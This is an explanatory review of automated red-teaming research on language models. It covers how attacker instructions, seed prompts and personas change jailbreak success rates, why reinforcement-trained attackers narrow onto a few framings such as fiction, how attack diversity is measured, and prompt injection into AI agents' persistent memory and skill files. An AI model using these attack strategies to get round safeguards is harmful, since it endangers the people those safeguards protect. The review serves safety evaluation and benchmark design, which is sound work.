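The attacker model's instructions were based on five real templates from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. All five came from exercises for people. A model rewrote each template for three risk domains (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the low level named only the domain, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

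GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, wrote 100 attacks from each set for each of five open-weight target models and refined them using PAIR. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 were usable. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
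| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, but the effect of level of detail differed between domains. As the instructions became more detailed, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% at the high level of detail. The partial recovery in average success at that level therefore comes entirely from psychological harm.

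Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a closely guarded harm triggers refusals, while a broad instruction lets the attacker find something easier. On one target, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad instructions and about 5% with either of the more detailed versions. If they are right, broad instructions may raise the success rate by letting the attacker drift toward milder harms. This drift wouldn't be visible in the success rate, which counts every response above the judge's threshold equally.

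The more detailed instructions also changed the subject. In the autonomy domain, the medium-detail instruction was about copyright infringement, while the high-detail one asked for a long passage from a particular novel. A drop in success at the high level may mainly reflect the targets' resistance to copying novels rather than a general effect of detail. With only one such sequence per domain, the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of subject.

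Feffer and colleagues propose that short instructions let the attacker model rely on its existing knowledge and long instructions give it material for a cover story, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They did not test this explanation, though a few examples in their paper fit it.

### Why the effects of examples and definitions are uncertain

Feffer and colleagues assigned the risk domain and the level of detail. They did not assign length, examples or definitions, which depended on the templates and on how the model rewrote them. Only the Anthropic and UK templates contain examples, and only the Meta and UK templates define harm. Testing the effect of examples or of definitions therefore means comparing two templates with the other three, and the two groups also differ in many other ways.

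The published averages show how much this could matter. Let A, M and U be the success rates for the Anthropic, Meta and UK templates. If each template supplied about the same number of usable attacks, then:

(A + U) / 2 = 21.7%

(M + U) / 2 = 15.1%

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives A − M = 13.2 percentage points. Anthropic's template, which has examples but no definitions, did far better than Meta's, which has definitions but no examples. But Anthropic's original also encourages people to be creative and ask open questions on sensitive topics, while Meta's is about offensive language and limits messages to 30 words. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

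At least one instruction in the "without definitions" group also contained a definition. The model that rewrote the templates received a definition of the risk every time, and it repeated that definition almost word for word in a KAIST instruction. Feffer and colleagues still classed that instruction as having none, because they had labelled the original templates.

### How much instructions matter

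Feffer and colleagues compared the influence of the instructions with that of the target model using odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. A typical change of risk domain shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. If an attack starts with a 17% chance of success, the first factor would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The risk domain the attacker was told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model it was attacking.

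The risk domain matters about as much as the target model only when the targets are about equally well defended. Three of the five targets came from the Mistral family and two from the GLM family, and they performed fairly similarly. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model, whose name they withheld, the differences between targets became much larger, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.7 for a change of target instead of 1.31.

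The four features of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target, domain and template raised this to about 10%. Whether a particular attack succeeds depends mostly on other things, such as its exact wording. But small effects on single attacks can still change an overall result. Long instructions produced 29% more successes than medium ones, enough to reverse a close comparison between two models tested with different instructions.

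Feffer and colleagues also used the frontier model to check their results. When they sent it the original attacks, the level of detail, examples and definitions had significant effects, but length did not. When they used a version of it to rewrite the instructions and write the attacks, success rates rose, and the patterns for detail and length largely held.

The results for examples and definitions pointed the same way as before, but in the main test they were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182). They became highly significant once Feffer and colleagues removed the part of the statistical model that allowed for other differences between templates. They removed it because, with only five templates, it overlaps with the two features. But because of that overlap, five templates are too few to show whether examples help or whether two effective templates happen to contain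 them.

The replication partly addresses the main experiment's reliance on one attacker model, but a single judge made every rating, and another might have produced different rates. There is good evidence that instructions affect results, but weaker evidence for any particular rule about writing them. A developer who finds few failures in some domain should at least try different instructions before attributing the result to the target model, and should publish the instructions with the result.

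### What seeds pass on

Seeds give the attacker model something to vary. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used them to test image generators. Its seeds came from Adversarial Nibbler, an international public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe images. The prompt "Friday Prayers", for example, produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services.

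The researchers selected 1,000 of these prompts as seeds, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They identified seven attack strategies from the participants' notes, including vague wording and changing the place or social group in a prompt. Four language models wrote variants of every seed using every strategy, and an automatic step kept four dissimilar variants for each combination of seed and strategy. This gave 28 new prompts per seed, except in a few cases where the models refused, for a total of 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the human prompts had taken months.

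Quaye and colleagues describe the new prompts' average success rate as comparable to that of the original human prompts. Averaged over their three image classifiers, it was 26% for the new prompts and 25% for the originals. But the share of flagged images fell from 41% to 31% on a nudity detector and from 18% to 12% on a broader classifier of inappropriate images, while it rose from 15% to 36% on a safety filter for sexual content. The comparison is also uneven, because the human results came from images that participants had chosen to submit, while the researchers ran every new prompt through five image generators.

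The new prompts named 535 different places, compared with 58 in the seeds, and spread their mentions more evenly across them. Some of this increase was inevitable, since there were almost 28 times as many prompts and changing the place was one of the seven strategies. A new place name can expose a regional bias that the original prompt would have missed. But it doesn't add a new idea about how an image generator might fail, and what the model writes about the place may itself be a stereotype. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a narrow set of seeds can lead the model to repeat or amplify existing biases instead of finding new weaknesses.

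So seeds reflect their writers' ideas about what can go wrong, including the gaps in those ideas, but not necessarily how often people tried each one. The original collection had eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones, but the researchers gave both categories 250 seeds. They also weighted all seven strategies equally, although participants had often used vague wording and rarely used double meanings. Equal weighting makes sense in a search for failures, but it discards some of the little evidence available about what real people do.

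### Personas and attack success

Adding a persona changes who is supposed to be asking. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites seed prompts to fit a chosen harm category and attack style. The researchers wrote four personas: two "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model generated the personas. The seeds were up to 150 prompts from HarmBench, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers.

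Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, extended the test to six target models. The table compares the success rates from the two papers.

| Persona | GPT-4o as target (2025) | Average of six targets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
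| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

The expert personas raised the success rate in both papers. The two handwritten personas of ordinary users raised it slightly against GPT-4o, but across the six models their success rate was below the baseline. Deng and colleagues think the expert personas did better because their descriptions include motives and relevant skills, whereas details such as age, occupation and family mainly make the prompts more varied.

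This is plausible, but it depends heavily on four handwritten characters. The most successful one, the historical revisionist, worked largely by moving the attacks toward a style that RainbowPlus already used. It may have raised the success rate by making the model use a good technique more often, which requires no knowledge of real historical revisionists.

A different problem with the generated personas is that they contain no independent evidence about who makes the seed requests. The model reads a request and generates a persona to suit it, such as a "copyright violator", and a second model call scores how well the two fit. Everything in the persona therefore comes from the request or from the model's existing associations.

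### Personas without seeds

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) used no seeds. The attacker, Mistral Large 2, adopted one persona at a time from an existing collection that language models had created from web text. As each persona, it wrote a one-line question meant to draw out risky information indirectly. A second model, the verifier, predicted how many of six small target models each question would defeat. The hard set contains 820 questions with a score of six, and the medium set contains 6,342 with a score of five. The attacker also revised questions with low scores.

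On eight larger models, the hard set's success rate ranged from 43.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83.8% for a DeepSeek model. None of the four human red-teaming datasets that Diao and colleagues tried exceeded 8% on any of these models. But they had selected their own questions for predicted success, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personas.

They came closer by generating 100,000 questions with personas and 100,000 without. The verifier gave a score of five or six to 373 questions in the first group and 26 in the second, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Personas probably help, but the exact ratio is doubtful because the verifier was trained on questions written with personas and may have been less accurate on the others.

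The successful personas in the hard set do not look much like attackers. About 21% worked in healthcare or wellness, 19% in construction and 14% in manufacturing. Half had advanced skills, and only 2.4% had a negative attitude. In one example from the hard set, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols, and GPT-4o lists general weaknesses and ways to fix them. In an example from the medium set, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for an infection.

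A careful attacker might well pose as a professional, so such questions belong in a test. But some of the high success rate may come from counting ordinary help as harmful. When Diao and colleagues asked the eight models only whether each question in the hard set was risky, GPT-4o flagged 70%, Claude 42%, and the other six fewer than 20% each. Diao and colleagues conclude that the questions hide their intent well, but the result would be the same if many of the questions were fairly harmless.

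The judge, Llama Guard 2, agreed well with three human experts on 200 entries, with an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would mean perfect agreement). But the experts followed Llama Guard's own guidelines, so their agreement suggests only that the judge applies its definition of harm fairly consistently. The definition itself could still be too broad.

### Knowledge or stereotype

None of these three studies shows that personas add knowledge of real attackers. A language model was probably trained on court records and news reports about criminals, and a persona might prompt it to use them. But it was also trained on a great deal of crime fiction. The researchers did not compare their prompts with those of real attackers, so they can't tell which kind of material the personas brought out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to imitate realistically what people with these identities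 would do.

In the 2026 paper, 11 industry practitioners tried writing personas themselves. One observed that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members. This is the main objection to generated personas. A prompt from an imagined immigrant or pensioner may reflect the model's portrayal of such people more than what they would ask.

People have a similar problem when they imagine attackers. Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote at least one persona based on themselves, with details such as cooking or video games. When they invented someone else, they focused on expertise and skills. One created a spy who knew three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. One participant who wrote as "I" said, "I kept pulling back." Participants were more willing to push toward harmful content through an invented character, so the personas based on themselves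 tended to produce milder attacks.

A high success rate does not show that a persona is realistic, because a caricature can get past a safeguard that stops a realistic beginner. If developers keep only the personas that succeed, they will end up with characters that exploit the target's weaknesses, whether or not such people exist.

Deng and colleagues also warn that demographic personas can turn a marginalized group into a convenient means of attack. They argue that identity should be part of the test condition, not the threat model. On this view, the stay-at-home mother persona tests whether a chatbot's safeguards work when a request comes from someone like her, and its success rate doesn't measure whether mothers attack chatbots. They recommend reporting the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded. Their argument is a good defence of using ordinary-user personas to test equal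 treatment, but it doesn't cover the expert personas, which are supposed to represent attackers.

A persona can add knowledge of attackers only if it draws on a source of that knowledge, and three of the practitioners suggested past incidents. A persona based on the scam operation in Poipet, for instance, could specify that one group runs several kinds of fraud at once, a detail that a model asked to invent "a scammer" might leave out. Such a persona would still reflect only what investigators had found, but developers could check it against a record.

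## How automated attackers narrow and how diversity is measured

Many developers also train the attacker model, usually by reinforcement learning. Training makes its attacks more successful but tends to make them more alike. For example, the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues kept using the word "invisible". A dataset from such an attacker rests on a threat assumption that nobody chose, namely that real attackers will mostly do whatever worked best on one target model during one training run.

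### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more probable. In one common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful goal, and each attack is compared with the rest of its group. Let r be 1 if the judge counts an attack as a success and 0 if not. The attack's advantage is

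A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose 4 attacks in a group of 16 succeed. Then r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If three of the successes use a familiar strategy and the fourth uses a new one, all four get the same advantage, so the familiar strategy receives three times as much reinforcement. A new strategy that fails on its first attempt gets the same negative advantage as any other failure. If all 16 attacks succeed with the same strategy, every advantage is zero, so the group does not train the attacker to try anything else.

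Small differences in success rate can compound during training. For example, an attacker might start by using two strategies equally often, one that succeeds 30% of the time and another that succeeds 20% of the time. If each round of training changes their shares in proportion to those rates, then after ten rounds the first strategy is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as common as the second and makes up 98% of the attacks. The second has almost disappeared from the data, even though it still works two-thirds as often as the first. Real training is less regular, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the attacker close to the original model. Without that penalty, a reward based only on success would not bring the second strategy back.

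The loss matters most when the attacks will train a defender or serve as a survey of the target's weaknesses.

### Four measures of diversity

Self-BLEU measures word overlap. For an attack x and a phrase length of n words, its basic ingredient is

overlap_n(x) = (n-word phrases in x that also occur in other attacks) / (all n-word phrases in x)

The full Self-BLEU score combines several phrase lengths and corrects for repeated phrases and short texts. A lower score means more diversity. But as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, Self-BLEU compares the form of texts, not their meaning. An attacker can lower its score by telling the same cover story in different words.

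Mean pairwise cosine distance is meant to catch such paraphrases. An encoder model converts each attack x into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between attacks x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖)

and the measure is the average of d over all pairs. Unfortunately, the embedding reflects the subject of an attack as well as its strategy. If an attacker applies one template to a hundred different crimes, the results may be far apart. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a method for training attackers that converse over several messages, identifies this as a confound in existing diversity rewards. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing only attacks that have the same goal.

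Entropy measures how evenly the attacks are spread over attack families. If p_k is the share of family k and there are K families, normalized entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

Normalized entropy (H) is 0 when every attack belongs to one family and 1 when all the families are equally common. With four families, shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.42. H depends on the chosen list of families, and an attack that combines two strategies usually gets only one label. H also doesn't show which family dominates, so it can stay the same when one dominant family replaces another.

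Grid coverage, the share of cells with at least one attack, is the simplest of the four measures. It treats a cell with one attack the same as a cell with a thousand. Some researchers therefore add a quality-diversity score, which is the sum of the judge's scores for the best attack in each cell. Neither measure detects differences between attacks when the grid's axes don't describe those differences.

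### Remedies from 2024 and 2025

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* added novelty to the attacker's reward. One term penalized word overlap with earlier attacks:

B(x) = −Σ SelfBLEU(x, n), summed over phrase lengths n from 1 to K

A second term penalized similarity between embeddings. These rewards used two of the measures just described, so they also inherited their weaknesses.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead used a grid of ten categories of harm, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role-play and false claims of authority. Each of the 100 cells held the best prompt found so far for its combination. At every step, the program picked an existing prompt and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts were weak. A language model rewrote the prompt twice, first for the new category and then for the new style.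 The program discarded versions too similar to the original and sent the others to the target. A judge then compared the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and the cell stored whichever prompt had produced the more harmful answer.

Choosing the cell in advance stopped the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two small Llama models, and 98% against two other small models. Samvelyan and colleagues stated that the chosen features determine which kinds of diversity the method pursues. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores several prompts in each cell but keeps the same two axes.

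At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of goals from the writing of attacks. A language model first produced thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, with a reward for differing from its earlier ones:

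R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

To keep this reward from measuring the subject again, they removed the part of each embedding that the goals could account for and compared the rest, which they treated as style. They also penalized length, because the attacker could otherwise look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows their results against GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns are average cosine distances, and the second uses only the style part of the embeddings.

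| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, one attempt per goal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, rewarded for a different style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success-only attacker was almost always effective and wrote nearly the same thing every time. The new method recovered much of the lost variety, while the curiosity-trained attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher measured diversity. (Its success rate also varied widely between three training runs.)

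But "success" in this table means that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the target's answer. Measured by the goals' own tests, the single-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time and the multi-attempt versions 3%. The attackers were largely eliciting whatever the moderation tool would flag instead of pursuing their assigned goals. A varied list of goals therefore does not guarantee that the attacks will cover varied harms.

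The method did better on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads. The only measure of success there was the goal's own test. The version rewarded for style succeeded 35% of the time, and its attacks were nearly as diverse as the untrained model's (0.20 versus 0.23).

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the grid to train attackers. They crossed 14 categories of harm with 11 styles to make 154 cells and trained four attackers, each covering some of the styles. An attack's reward was the product of its scores for harmfulness, match to the requested category and match to the requested style. The method filled 96% to 98% of the grid on three targets. An earlier method that rewards varied embeddings filled 74% to 80%, and ordinary reinforcement learning filled 58% to 68%.

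The new method could be expected to have an advantage, because it trained on the same grid that Wang and colleagues used to score it. A filled cell may also contain a weak attack. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 98%, but the quality-diversity score of 93.9 averages only 0.61 per cell, where 1 would mean that the judge was certain the best answer was unsafe. When a different model relabelled the styles, the method still came first, though its scores fell somewhat. Wang and colleagues left the effect of using a different grid to future work.

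Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the category and style it was written for, without using a classifier to check that it fits. When Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming on their own grid and classified the prompts afterwards, the prompts filled only 40% to 66% of the cells. Some prompts may not have belonged in the cells they were written for, although this set-up also differed from the original in other ways.

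### Joint training and two remedies that failed

In joint training, also called co-training, the attacker and the defender learn in turn. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both with GRPO and found that the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, mostly fiction. This happened even though joint training should encourage variety, since the attacker needs a new strategy once the defender learns to resist the old one.

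Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on the attacker's choice of words. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The entropy of those probabilities is high when many continuations are likely and low when one dominates, and it tends to fall during training. The first remedy added a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker to settle on its strategy. The second rebalanced each training update to keep entropy roughly constant.

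They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1, and sampled eight attacks per goal.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Rebalancing changed very little. The bonus improved both diversity measures but lowered the success rate by about ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that the bonus had mainly changed surface details, such as replacing a novel with a documentary or a training course. The harmful request still came inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Someone who saw only Self-BLEU fall from 0.42 to 0.30 might have concluded that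 the bonus worked.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the failure to the level at which the remedies operate. For example, an attacker can vary the plot unpredictably while always writing a story. This explanation fits the samples, but the comparison has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much training reduced diversity. The attacker was also rewarded for its own prompt, at half the weight of the reward for harmful answers, and this score partly measured how well the prompt followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Some of the narrowing may therefore have come from the instructions, and the researchers did not try training with several different sets of them.

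They also suggest, but did not test, that narrow attacks may explain a weakness in the jointly trained defender. Its failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but was still 24.0%, down from 39.3%, on a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

### Measuring the loss over three training runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with a simpler reward. The attacker received credit only for success, and its instructions suggested no strategies. In each round, the attacker (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) received two training updates, then the defender (Microsoft's Phi-4-mini) received one. Three runs lasted 12 rounds each.

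After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours that Tava had kept out of its training. Attack diversity retention compares the spread of these attacks with the spread before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between attacks on behaviour b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker. Each sum runs over the behaviours with at least two valid attacks both before training and after u updates. A value of 1 means no spread has been lost. Because every distance is between attacks on the same behaviour, differences in subject between behaviours cannot raise the score.

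In Run 1, the mean distance over the same 25 comparable behaviours fell from 0.221 before training to 0.143 after the last update. Retention, the ratio of the second mean to the first, was about 0.65 (0.64 using unrounded distances), so the attacker lost more than a third of its original spread.

Tava had decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The formal checks, run every four rounds, used fresh samples of attacks, so their values differ slightly from the one just calculated.

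| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention at round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention at round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention at round 12, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success at round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Average attack length in characters, before and after | 217, 410 | 222, 258 | 209, 431 |

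All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Diversity rose at first in two runs, in one of them to 1.66 times its starting value. A developer who measured diversity after one or two updates might have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

One dominant family of successful attacks also largely replaced another. Requests to put the content into another format, such as a summary or a list, fell from 53.2% of successes over the first three updates to 15.7% over the last three, while requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14.4% to 63.2%. Because the early successes were already concentrated in one family, normalized entropy, calculated from the published shares with Tava's eight categories, fell only from about 0.65 to 0.54.

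Runs 1 and 3 had the same final retention but different mixes of families. In Run 1, the fiction family supplied 79% to 85% of successes over the last four updates, whereas Run 3 ended with four families that each supplied between 17% and 32%. Average distance and family counts evidently measure different things. The family labels may be rough, since they came from the same encoder as the distances and no person checked them.

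Attack length may explain some of the lost diversity. Longer attacks tend to have embeddings that are closer together even before training, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and the intervals were no longer entirely below 0.75, though they stayed below 1. The matching was crude, because nearly all the trained attacks in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest of three length bands. Run 2 is more informative because its attacks became only 16% longer, yet it lost as much diversity as the others. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

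Tava stopped, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that retention was clearly below 0.75 in every run, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. Retention could also rise again, as it did in Run 1 when it went from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. All three runs used the same 26 behaviours, and Tava never ran the planned test on a larger held-out set. There is good evidence that these attackers became narrower on these behaviours, but the loss of 37% to 39% may not carry over to other models or goals.

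### Where the narrowing begins

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether a defender's learning narrows the attacker's range of strategies by closing them off until only a few still work. The defender learned in one run and stayed fixed in another, and in a third the attacker learned at half speed. The three runs could not show whether the defender's learning caused the narrowing.

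After 12 updates, retention was 0.891 with a learning defender and 0.496 with a fixed one. The defender's learning seems to delay narrowing because it sometimes forces the attacker to abandon a working strategy that a fixed defender would keep rewarding. With only one run per condition, the size of the gap is uncertain. The three earlier runs first dropped below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, which suggests that 0.891 is on the high side. But all three ended training above 0.496.

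Tava also compared each attack with its nearest neighbour among the previous round's attacks on the same behaviour. Attacks whose neighbour had succeeded were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, even with a fixed defender. From the first update on, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general. Rewarding success therefore pushes the attacker consistently toward similar attacks, and each update can push it further. The size of the updates and the cap on training examples seemed to matter little.

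Tava concludes that the success-only reward is the most likely cause but doesn't claim to have proved it. A direct test would change only the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that developers train an attacker against a varied pool of defenders, and the comparison between fixed and learning defenders gives some support to this suggestion. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker described in a later section, in this way.

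### Mixed results from diversity rewards

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA project, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used instructions to give the attacker much of its variety. Each of the 36,220 training prompts contained a general goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 34% to 85% on goals included in training. On goals kept out of training, the rate rose from 21% to 29% for the version that did best in validation, and to 38% for another version.

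Successful attacks from the untrained model were still slightly more diverse, on average, than those from the best of the trained models. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. Success and diversity don't always trade off, at least when the instructions keep supplying new material.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In one configuration, success fell slightly on familiar goals and rose on new ones, and the attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. In their best configuration, the same reward made training collapse and left the attacker with very low success rates. Every result came from a single run. The two rewards always had equal weight, so better tuning might have prevented the collapse. When the researchers read the attacks from the more diverse model, they could not identify any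 new features.

This reward's design may be part of the problem. It measured how far each attack was from a fixed set written by the untrained model, so an attacker could in principle score well by finding one unusual pattern and repeating it. *PIPETTE* (2026), a method for testing AI agents against prompt injection, addresses this weakness by keeping a dictionary of strategies already found and rewarding attacks that the dictionary doesn't cover. The dictionary has to grow during training, or the attacker could repeat a single new strategy indefinitely. It also has to keep old entries, or the attacker could cycle back to them.

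*PIPETTE* also reports that attackers trained with earlier diversity rewards could earn those rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that the attackers' estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. This agrees with what Bullwinkel and colleagues found by reading samples, although the remedies were different.

*CoFiBreak* rewards variety of strategy first and variety of content second. It found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the best earlier method. But it counts strategies using a list that stays fixed during training, so an entirely new kind of attack would earn no extra reward for being new.

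### What a full grid leaves out

Suppose a developer fills all 100 cells of a ten-by-ten grid of harms and styles with effective prompts, each a single message, as in Rainbow Teaming. Coverage is 100%, but the grid has no cell for an attacker who divides a task into harmless-looking requests and sends them in separate conversations, because the number of messages is neither a harm nor a style. Coverage would still be 100% if the target failed against every such attacker. This gap can be large, as GPT-5's results on split tasks showed in the biology test by Brown and colleagues.

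A missing axis is harder to notice than a missing category because it leaves no empty cells in the grid. Every prompt in the dataset may have the same value on that axis, such as one message, one language, or one attacker working alone.

Adding axes makes the omission visible but changes what the percentage means. If the developer distinguishes attacks in one message from attacks in several, the grid has 200 cells and the same prompts cover 50% of it. If the developer also distinguishes five languages, the grid has 1,000 cells and coverage falls to 10%, although the prompts and the target are the same. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the axes are published with it.

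*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests personal AI agents such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files that they reload for later tasks. An attacker who gets a malicious instruction into one of those files can influence the agent long afterwards. Li and colleagues crossed 9 kinds of harm with 12 attack strategies to make 108 pairings. They found that a generator without guidance keeps returning to a few familiar pairings, so they regularly give theirs a summary of which pairings have few examples and which patterns it has overused.

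Within the first 500 successful attacks, the generator covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings (88%) for attacks that start from an already poisoned file, and more than 65 (60%) for attacks that have to get the poison into the file first. The second kind also succeeded less often, so some of its uncovered pairings may be attacks that are hard to carry out rather than ideas the generator missed.

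The finished benchmark has 330 cases and covers 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%. But Li and colleagues also distinguish those two stages of attack and five types of file. Crossing all four features gives 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 combinations. Only 300 of the cases belong to this larger grid, so they can cover at most 28% of it. Some combinations may make no sense, and few developers would try to fill them all, but the benchmark looks much more complete when coverage is measured with two features instead of four.

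Even the larger grid is limited to one type of attacker. In Li and colleagues' written threat model, the attacker can reach the agent only through its surroundings, such as emails, web pages, files and skills. They exclude attackers who can send the agent messages as if they were its user, partly because a user's request to edit a settings file is hard to call harmful. The restriction is reasonable, and because they state it, a reader can see that the benchmark doesn't test what happens when someone takes over the user's account. More output from the same generator would not fill this gap. Statistical methods (explained in a later section) can estimate how many attack families a generator has yet to produce, but the estimates don't cover attacks that its instructions rule out.

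## Test prompts that announce their own harmful intent

Many test prompts state their harmful purpose very openly, with triggering cues such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Fraudsters who sought remote jobs under false identities gave no such cues when they asked a chatbot for cover letters. Few grids of harms and attack styles record how openly a prompt states its purpose.

The way test prompts are produced probably favours these cues. A person or model asked to write a harmful request has to make the harm clear within a sentence or two, because a test prompt usually has no account history or earlier conversation to reveal it. If the instructions name a category such as identity theft, the easiest way to fit the category is to repeat its name. Filtering then favours prompts whose harm is most obvious. Attacker models also imitate their seed prompts, so cues can spread from one dataset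 to the next.

### Repeated words and repeated requests

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, which have supplied seeds for many later datasets. They removed common words and instructions such as "write", then displayed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases as word clouds. Phrases about stealing information, hacking databases and committing identity theft stood out. They also count some milder expressions, such as "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions", as cues when they appear in a harmful request. This makes the category rather broad, since ordinary users often ask for step-by-step instructions.

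The word clouds show that the two datasets use a narrow and blunt vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter also argue that even minimally capable attackers rarely write this way, but they did not compare the datasets with any real attacks. Anthropic's records of banned accounts suggest that some attackers do ask fairly openly.

The evidence on duplicates is stronger. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into an embedding and called a request unique if its similarity to every other request in the dataset was below a threshold. They also tested random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another request at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99.

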